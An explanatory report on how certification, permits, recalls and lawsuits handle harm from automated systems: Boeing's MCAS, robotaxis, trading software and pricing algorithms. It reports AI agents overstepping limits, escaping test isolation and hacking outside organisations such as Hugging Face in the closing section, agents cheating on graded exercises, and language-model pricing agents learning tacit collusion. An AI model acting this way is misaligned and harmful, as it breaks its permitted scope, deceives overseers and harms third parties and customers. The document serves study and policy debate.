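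Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. It also gives the FAA more control over which company employees act on the agency's behalf, and limits how much certification work on critical features the FAA can delegate until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) urged the FAA to put the act into effect "without delay".

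Changing Boeing itself has been much harder. The 2021 settlement was supposed to improve its compliance, but prosecutors concluded three years later that Boeing hadn't done enough. The panel that came off in 2024 was missing bolts, a manufacturing fault that better design certification wouldn't have caught. A later audit found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. So five years after the second crash, neither punishment nor advance rules had clearly fixed the company.

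### Did certification fail, or did self-certification?

There is a good case that certification itself failed. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process and that the FAA had still badly misunderstood MCAS. FAA guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in an old design. The FAA itself, not a Boeing employee acting for it, also exempted the MAX from the modern alerting requirement and let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual.

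Others see the MAX as a failure of self-certification. Unlike the regulator of American carmakers, the FAA kept the final decision, but it depended on Boeing for the facts about MCAS. The OIG found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash, and that Boeing's arrangements didn't give its authorized representatives enough independence.

Self-certification seems to explain more of what went wrong with MCAS. If FAA engineers had done the work delegated to Boeing's representatives, they would probably have heard about the 2016 redesign and might have asked why one faulty sensor could push the nose down repeatedly. But they might also have accepted that pilots would respond in four seconds, because the FAA's guidance assumed it. The FAA relied on company engineers for decades while accident rates fell, so delegation is not always unsafe. It is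 most dangerous when the company has a commercial reason to make a new feature look routine, as Boeing did with MCAS.

The OIG made 14 recommendations, and its website still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft. That rule allowed Boeing to add new flight-control software to a design from 1967.

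## How have permits, recalls and lawsuits worked for driverless cars?

Unlike an airliner, a driverless car in the United States doesn't need federal approval before it can carry passengers. Its maker certifies that it meets federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, as with other American cars, but none of these standards tests whether software can drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a safety defect turns up later, and states can add their own rules. Europe and Britain rely more on approval in advance.

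| Place | What a company needs before it runs cars without a driver | What the authority can do afterwards | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Its own declaration that the vehicle meets equipment standards | Investigate, order a recall, fine a company that hides defects | In use |
| California | Testing and deployment permits, and a separate permit to charge fares | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permits | Stricter rules adopted in April 2026 |
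| EU | Type approval of the driving system, and national permission to operate | Withdraw approval or order a recall | Rules in force since 2022 |
| Britain | Authorisation of the vehicle, with a named company answerable for its driving | Fine the company, suspend authorisation, prosecute for false safety information | Act passed in 2024, main scheme planned for late 2027 |

### What the approvals involve

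California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the stages in that state, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the main permits. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to run a commercial service. Each phase of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, so its fleet would cover 50,000 miles in a little over four hours. Testing over that distance can expose a badly flawed system but not a rare fault. The DMV therefore relies mostly on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicles and the way the company runs them are safe. This means it depends on the company's honesty,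 as the FAA did with Boeing.

The state's utilities commission (CPUC) controls permission to charge fares. In an August 2026 letter, it approved a filing that Waymo had first submitted in January (CPUC, 2026).

In Europe, countries that belong to a UN agreement accept each other's type approvals. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while a driver stays ready to take over. The EU's 2022 rules extend approval to vehicles with no driver, though at first for no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Authorities audit the maker's safety management and test the vehicle. A UN working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving in general in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June, but rules adopted then couldn't take effect before 2027.

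Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals most directly with the question of who the driver is. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person sitting in the car is immune from prosecution for its driving while the system is in control. The vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and prosecutors can also charge senior managers. As written, the Act fills several of the gaps that the cases below expose. Nobody knows yet how it works in practice, because the government planned only small pilot services for 2026.

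### A traffic ticket with no driver

In September 2025, a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno, California, according to the Miami Herald. The officers couldn't write a ticket because California law tied citations for moving violations to "drivers", which police forces took to mean human drivers, according to Wheelfront.

A fine or the risk of losing a licence can't make software more careful, but the state could fine the company instead. San Francisco already does this for parking, by ticketing the vehicle's owner. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 and paid $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. It received about 350 tickets a month in 2025 and 630 a month in 2026, though its fleet was growing, so the rate per car may not have risen.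 Waymo's behaviour still looks a lot like that of Holmes's "bad man", who treats a fine as the price of doing something convenient.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a moving violation. The state chose not to add a fine. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure. An officer can leave the notice in the car with the registration papers or send it to the company. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit.

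A notice may suit software better than a ticket would, though critics object that it carries no penalty. If ten cars in a fleet make the same illegal U-turn, the cause is probably a single fault, and the DMV can see the pattern and restrict the whole fleet. The April rules let it limit a fleet's size, speed, location or the weather it drives in. The DMV is more likely to use these limits than to suspend a popular service outright. The scheme relies on the DMV acting on the notices it receives.

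### Uber: a conviction after five years

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on a phone. The car's sensors had picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving.

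The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and received three years' probation.

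The case is a common example of a moral crumple zone, though Vasquez's job was to watch the road. Her conviction came far too late to affect the car. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests there within eight days of the crash, and Uber stopped testing elsewhere too. When it resumed in Pittsburgh that December, two years before selling the business, it had switched the Volvo's braking back on and put two employees in each car. These useful changes came within nine months, from some mixture of the suspension, the investigation and bad publicity, while prosecutors were still deciding whom to charge.

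### Cruise: the permit mattered more than the fines

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet as its software carried out a routine manoeuvre, pulling over to clear the lane.

| Response | Date | Time after the crash | Result |
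|---|---|---|---|
| DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits | October 2023 | 22 days | Driverless service stopped in California |
| Recall | November 2023 | 5 weeks | New software for 950 cars |
| Utilities commission penalty | June 2024 | 8 months | $112,500 |
| NHTSA penalty | September 2024 | 12 months | $1.5 million |
| Criminal fine | November 2024 | 13 months | $500,000 |
| GM stopped funding the robotaxi business | December 2024 | 14 months | End of the service |

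The fines add up to $2.1 million, about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. They punished the company for what it told regulators, or failed to tell them, about the dragging, much as the charge against Boeing concerned what it hid from the FAA. Losing both driverless permits hurt Cruise far more and halted the service before anyone had proved fault in court. A California State Assembly analysis of the state's permit holders also records the loss of the permits.

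GM had other reasons to give up, including the cost of catching up with Waymo. But if a permit can decide a company's future, the regulator has to use that power carefully. The recall fixed the fault within weeks, but the suspension lasted longer, largely because the DMV no longer trusted what Cruise said.

### Tesla: a very large verdict, still under appeal

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes but leaves a human driver in charge, so a Tesla using it isn't a driverless car. The lawsuit over the death of Naibel Benavides Leon is still relevant because a jury held Tesla partly responsible even though there was a driver to blame.

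In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to find a dropped phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% at fault and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

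In February 2026, a judge refused to overturn the verdict. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to throw it out, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut them to about $129 million. They argue that such awards discourage useful innovation. The appeal was still pending that month, more than seven years after the crash.

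The verdict seems to have changed how Tesla handles lawsuits. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes a series of confidential settlements since the judge's ruling, including one in September over a Model S that hit a fire engine. Settlements cost money, which gives Tesla a reason to make its cars safer, but as with Boeing's settlements, other manufacturers learn little from them.

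It is harder to find a change in the cars that the Benavides verdict caused. Tesla recalled about two million of them in December 2023, before the verdict, to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. The threat of lawsuits may have contributed to that recall, which came more than two years after NHTSA began investigating. Crashes continued, and NHTSA opened a review of the fix four months later. Critics also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla dropped it from its California marketing in early 2026, after the DMV threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars there. This was more than three years after the DMV's first complaint.

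### Waymo: a fix that didn't settle the matter

Waymo's cars are supposed to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that these aims came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. A car that had correctly stopped for a bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past it.

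Waymo traces the fault to an incident on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and corrected all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after the cars were fixed. By then it knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Austin school district counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off. TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports that Waymo refused, according to the district, and that at least five of the incidents happened after the company said it had issued an update.

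A later case suggests why a software correction wasn't enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a morning in Austin that January. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the extended stop arms, so human approval had made it less safe. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the Waymo did no worse than they did, but the law required all six vehicles to wait.

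On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that opening an inquiry isn't a finding of fault and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

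Waymo's freeway problems that same autumn allow a comparison between a recall and a permit. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 because they could drive into closed construction zones. Waymo had paused freeway trips in May and resumed them later in the year. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none of which involved a collision.

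Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, six days after three of them entered a closure near Burlingame. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, including in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the DMV has no authority. It also issued a new recall of all 4,488 cars, but the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

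After the June recall, Waymo decided when its cars were ready to return, but under the restricted permit it has to show the DMV that they can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The restriction stops the danger but doesn't fix the fault. Nobody outside Waymo seems to know how to fix it, and Waymo may not know yet either.

### Are driverless cars safer than people?

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, Potter reports. The best published studies support a large reduction, although Waymo staff helped write them.

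Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported human crashes in the same cities, adjusting for the kinds of street the cars used. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. A 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead, which avoids some of the problems with police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26.

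A different benchmark probably wouldn't eliminate differences this large. But the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it is easier than matching a sober driver in a new car. The studies also cover mostly city streets in places that Waymo chose, so they provide little evidence about freeways. Crash rates also leave out the times Waymo's cars passed school buses without hitting anyone.

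Deaths are an even weaker guide. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At two million miles a week, it would have reached about 244 million by the end of November 2026, and probably more because its fleet was growing. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had roughly three over 244 million miles. A fleet with half that death rate would still have about a one-in-five chance of recording three or more.

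Some of this evidence exists only because of an advance rule. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. After a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

### What the crash figures say about regulation

Waymo has operated under permits, the threat of lawsuits and intense public attention at the same time, and there is no similar fleet that lacked one of the three to compare it with. The figures therefore can't support crediting California's permits for Waymo's record, or concluding that cars this safe don't need permits.

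Comparing states doesn't solve this problem. Arizona asks for much less in advance than California does, but even if Waymo's cars crash as rarely there, California's rules may be part of the reason. Waymo also has to satisfy California's DMV, so those rules may be protecting people in Arizona. The nationwide freeway pause shows that one state's permit can affect driving in other states.

The record also leaves out companies that failed. Uber and Cruise no longer run robotaxis, so judging the industry by Waymo means looking only at the company that survived. A system with a good average can still have a serious fault in rare situations. In September 2023, Cruise published its own comparison showing 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over its first million driverless miles, and the San Francisco crash happened within days.

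### Do strict entry rules cost lives?

If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, delaying them can lead to more deaths, as with medical devices. Kalra and Groves, of the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that allowing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, and improving them over time, would save far more lives over the following decades than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

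The number of lives lost to delay depends on how many miles the cars would have driven. Suppose they cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers do. A fleet that covers 100 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace in late 2025, would save about one life a year, and one that covers 10 billion would save 96. Few lives are lost to delay while a fleet is small, which is also when the regulator knows least about it. Many more are lost if the delay continues once there is good evidence that the cars are safe. This supports California's strict, staged entry, provided that the DMV relaxes its demands as the evidence comes in.

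The reply is weaker when a small fleet would have grown quickly. A year's delay at the start can then push back every later year of growth, and the number of lives lost is closer to 96 than to one. But a company that deploys too early and hurts people can set back the whole industry, as some feared after the Cruise crash.

The freeway ban is hard to judge. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision, and because of the ban some passengers presumably now travel with human drivers, who are more likely to crash. But the people in danger were road workers, who gain little from robotaxis and can't choose to avoid them. One car entering a closed lane at speed could kill several of them. The DMV might have kept more of the safety benefit by banning Waymo only from stretches with planned closures, if the state could supply a reliable list of them and the cars would reliably avoid those stretches.

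## What happens when trading and pricing software causes harm?

Trading software can nearly ruin the firm that runs it in less than an hour, whereas California's DMV took six days to ban Waymo's cars from the freeways, which is quick for a regulator. Pricing software causes harm more slowly, and it creates a different legal problem because customers can overpay even when nobody has broken the law.

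### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a router, the program that the American stockbroker Knight Capital used to send orders to the exchanges, sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2013), traced the failure to 2005, when Knight moved some code and broke a function in the router that it no longer meant to use but had never deleted. In late July 2012, staff installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some customers' orders triggered the broken function. The router no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

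Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight Capital had sent a group of employees 97 emails that pointed to the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a rival the following July.

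Few firms have had a better reason to prevent an accident than Knight, which was the main victim of its own software and suffered the loss immediately, without anyone having to sue. The $12 million penalty came 14 months later and was less than 3% of the loss. By then the merger had changed who owned the firm, so part of the penalty fell on people who'd had nothing to do with the failure. The prospect of losing $460 million hadn't made Knight careful, so the prospect of losing another $12 million probably wouldn't have either. As at Boeing, the people in charge apparently didn't realize what their software could do.

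Fear of losses may still lead some trading firms to install good controls, and those firms wouldn't appear in SEC press releases. The SEC's market access rule, an advance rule adopted in 2010, also failed to prevent Knight's error. It already required brokers to have safeguards against this kind of error, and Knight was the first firm the SEC charged with breaking it. Knight had reviewed its controls, but mostly by listing the ones it had and checking that they worked, without focusing on what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

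### Stopping the orders

Knight most needed a pre-trade limit, which stops an order from leaving the firm if it would take the firm past a set amount. Suppose Knight's unwanted positions grew evenly to $4.5 billion, at $100 million a minute, and its losses also grew evenly. A $200 million limit would have stopped the router after two minutes, with losses of about $20 million. Knight had set such limits, but the SEC found that the firm's controls couldn't block orders that exceeded them.

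The EU has more detailed rules. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, adds that a single decision by the firm should be enough. The firm must also have clear methods for testing an algorithm before it deploys or substantially updates it, according to the version in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA. (Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU.)

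A kill switch can't undo completed trades, and somebody has to decide to press it. At Knight's rate of loss, a five-minute discussion would have cost $50 million. Automatic limits are therefore more important, but their effect depends heavily on whether people can override them, as a later accident shows. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citi's controls blocked $255 billion outright. The trader could let the rest through by dismissing a pop-up of warnings without reading them all, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citi £61.6 million.

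### Do price bands and halts work?

Price bands and trading halts protect the rest of the market from a firm whose own controls fail. US exchanges block trades in a stock at prices too far from its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts the whole market for 15 minutes.

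The best-known evidence for advance safeguards comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. An automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But this was a single event, and prices might have recovered without the pause.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Kim and Rhee (1997) compared stocks on the Tokyo exchange that hit their daily price limit with stocks that almost did. Those that hit it stayed volatile for longer, which suggests that the limits partly postponed price changes instead of preventing them. A halt can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after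 a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator dropped the rule. In the US, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual stocks and funds on 24 August 2015 made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

American exchanges halted the whole market four times in March 2020. An industry review concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect, though the exchanges that took part were reviewing their own rules. China's thresholds may have been too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry.

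Price bands and trading halts would not have helped Knight much. A price band doesn't stop a firm from making millions of slightly bad trades at fairly normal prices, so the firm's own limit has to catch them. Bands and halts seem worth having as a backup, but the case for pre-trade limits is stronger because a limit on one firm gives nobody else a reason to panic.

### How software learns not to compete

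Pricing software can harm customers while working as its owner wants. Two shops compete when each expects to gain by undercutting the other. But if each expects a price cut to start a price war, both may keep their prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello gave the first well-known demonstration that software can learn this, in 2020. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries out actions, keeps a running score for each, and increasingly picks those with the best scores. Two of these programs set prices against each other for many rounds in a simulated market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later used the same market on a larger scale. Each unit costs $1 to supply, and their demand formula gives these profits:

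| Prices in one round | Profit of the first firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms charge $1.47, the competitive price | $22.30 |
| Both charge $1.92, as a monopolist would | $33.70 |
| The first firm cuts to $1.66 while the second stays at $1.92 | $41.20 |

The first firm gains $7.50 for one round by undercutting. If the second firm responds by bringing both back to the competitive price, the first firm loses $11.40 in each round of the price war, so even a one-round price war makes the cut unprofitable. Nobody gave the programs this strategy, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a cut with several rounds of lower prices.

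Some economists doubted that firms would use Q-learning to set prices, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can exploit it, but language models arrive already trained. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices, yet prices rose above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed profit a second time, total profits came close to a monopolist's. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

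The agents' notes suggested that their goals included avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more. The main results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this behaviour can break down when the competitors differ. Two agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1, both instructed to consider long-run profit, charged 22% more than the competitive price. The figure fell to 10% when one of them considered only short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's prices. Three long-run agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, but five charged only 3% more. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because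 the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Fish and colleagues report that their result holds when firms use different pricing agents, so it is unclear how much variety among agents protects against collusion.

Telling the software not to collude may not prevent collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1 agents that still tended to collude after being told not to. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction, so the effect probably depends on the model.

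### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to publish their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day and faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures of this kind changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified.

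Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would adopt it, because they reasoned that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report in an article of the same title that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%.

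This is consistent with the software weakening competition, since a program that only predicted demand better should have helped monopolists too. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately. But the researchers had to infer who used the software, and they don't know whether neighbouring stations bought it from the same supplier.

The harm to each driver is too small to sue over. If a station's margin was eight cents a litre, a 40% increase in that margin adds about three cents a litre, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank.

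### Why there may be nobody to punish

Cartel law in most countries forbids competitors from agreeing on prices. If two neighbouring petrol stations each buy software to increase their profits, they have made no agreement, and the owners may not know what the software has learned. A prosecutor would find no secret meeting or incriminating email. Hacking law has a similar gap because it requires an intention that nobody may have had. Fish and colleagues imagine a cautious merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude and is told that it wouldn't. Even if every merchant in a market does this and acts in good faith, their customers can still pay collusive prices.

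Lawmakers have tolerated tacit collusion partly because people find it hard to sustain without talking to each other. *Collusion Risks* argues that this reason no longer applies when software can sustain it easily. Defenders of the current law reply that a station owner is allowed to look at the sign across the street and decide not to undercut it, and that software shouldn't face a stricter rule. Their argument is good if software holds back from undercutting about as often as people do, but the German results suggest that it may do so more often.

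Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem either. To award damages, a court would have to know what customers would have paid under competition. In the simulated market that price is $1.47, but nobody knows it for a real petrol station.

### RealPage and the landlords

The biggest American case over pricing software was easier to bring because it involved shared data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents. Renters began suing in late 2022, claiming that RealPage and about 50 large landlords had used it to collude. A court filing in October 2026 confirmed final approval of settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). No court decided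 whether the rents were too high, so it is hard to say whether the settlements are worth more or less than the landlords gained.

In the federal case against RealPage, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement in 2025 that is closer to a design mandate. According to the law firm Patterson Belknap, it would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' private data to calculate rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old and didn't come from active leases. A court-approved monitor would check compliance, and RealPage would not admit wrongdoing.

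Keppo and colleagues see their finding on unequal data as support for the government's theory. The support is fairly loose, because they gave one agent less data than the other, whereas the settlement restricts every landlord's data equally. The German stations also charged more using public prices. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called the settlement a "sham" because, as Hepner told Common Dreams, "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

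Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that some states are still pursuing RealPage and dispute its argument that the federal settlement ends their claims.

### California and New York

California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's AB 325 bars businesses from using shared pricing software that draws on competitors' data as part of a conspiracy, and bars anyone from coercing a business into following such software's recommendations. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. This helps plaintiffs in cases like RealPage's, but they still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion, so two stations whose separate programs learned not to compete would probably not be liable under AB 325.

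New York went further, but only for rents. Multifamily Dive (2026) describes its law as the first statewide ban on using pricing algorithms to set them. A landlord can break it by following recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function", even if no one can prove a conspiracy. RealPage sued, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked that part of the law. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects to some extent, and called the decision a "close call". New York argues that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, not speech, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026). It has asked the judge to reconsider.

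If the ruling stands, a program that recommends a rent to a landlord may have more constitutional protection than one that sets the rent itself, even though the landlord has more chance to refuse a recommendation.

### What should a pricing program be allowed to do?

An authority could try to prevent the harm by telling firms how their software may set prices. The obvious rules all have problems.

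| Possible rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Don't respond to a rival's price cut | Matching cuts is also how shops compete |
| Don't charge more than the competitive price | Nobody knows that price outside a simulation |
| Don't use competitors' prices | A shop that ignores them may charge more than it otherwise would |
| Don't tell the software to collude | Software can learn to do it without being told |

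Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that keep prices high by punishing a rival's price cuts. *Collusion Risks* proposes mandatory certification, which would require firms to show that their agents don't undermine competition. Because testing examines behaviour, nobody has to prove intent or understand how a model works. Critics object that simulated markets leave out much of what happens in real ones, such as changing costs and new competitors.

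A bigger difficulty is that a test's result depends on the opponent. Keppo and colleagues' long-run agent charged 22% more than the competitive price against a copy of itself, but only 2% more against a Q-learning program that had stopped learning. An authority that tested the agent only against that program would probably approve it. The result also depends on the agent's instructions, which a merchant can change after the test. And an agent that avoids price wars isn't malfunctioning, since it was told to maximize long-run profit and is doing that well. The authority would have to make it give up some of that profit, without being able to say exactly how much.

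Regulating the market may be easier than regulating the program. In 2011, Austria limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, while letting them cut prices at any time. An inspector can check compliance from a list of prices, whether a person or a program set them. A station that cuts its price to punish a rival must keep the lower price until the next noon, which makes punishment more expensive. But ordinary price cuts also become riskier, so such a rule could discourage the competition it is meant to protect.

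## What do the AI agent incidents of 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers while trying to finish their assigned tasks. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organizations. Most of the agents were taking tests of hacking skill, which developers use to assess how dangerous a model could be. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it is hard to measure the skill of a model that refuses to hack.

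### Four sets of incidents

The first three rows of the table draw on the testers' own accounts: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an assessment Anthropic published in September, and the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The last row draws on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

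| Incident | What the agents reached | Missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | 41 servers, credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories | Filters off, no monitoring of the agents' reasoning, and isolation that failed |
| Four incidents in Anthropic's tests | Outside companies' systems, including a security firm's database | Filters off, and internet access left open by mistake |
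| AISI's tests, July | Real people and an open-source project, with no resulting harm found | Filters off and internet access on by design, with no live monitoring |
| Medicare statistics portal, June | Public and non-public files, but apparently no patient records | The usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models |

OpenAI's agents were working on 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents that were stuck escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, because they guessed it might hold solutions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the right answer by cheating, but believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

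OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking tests but advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

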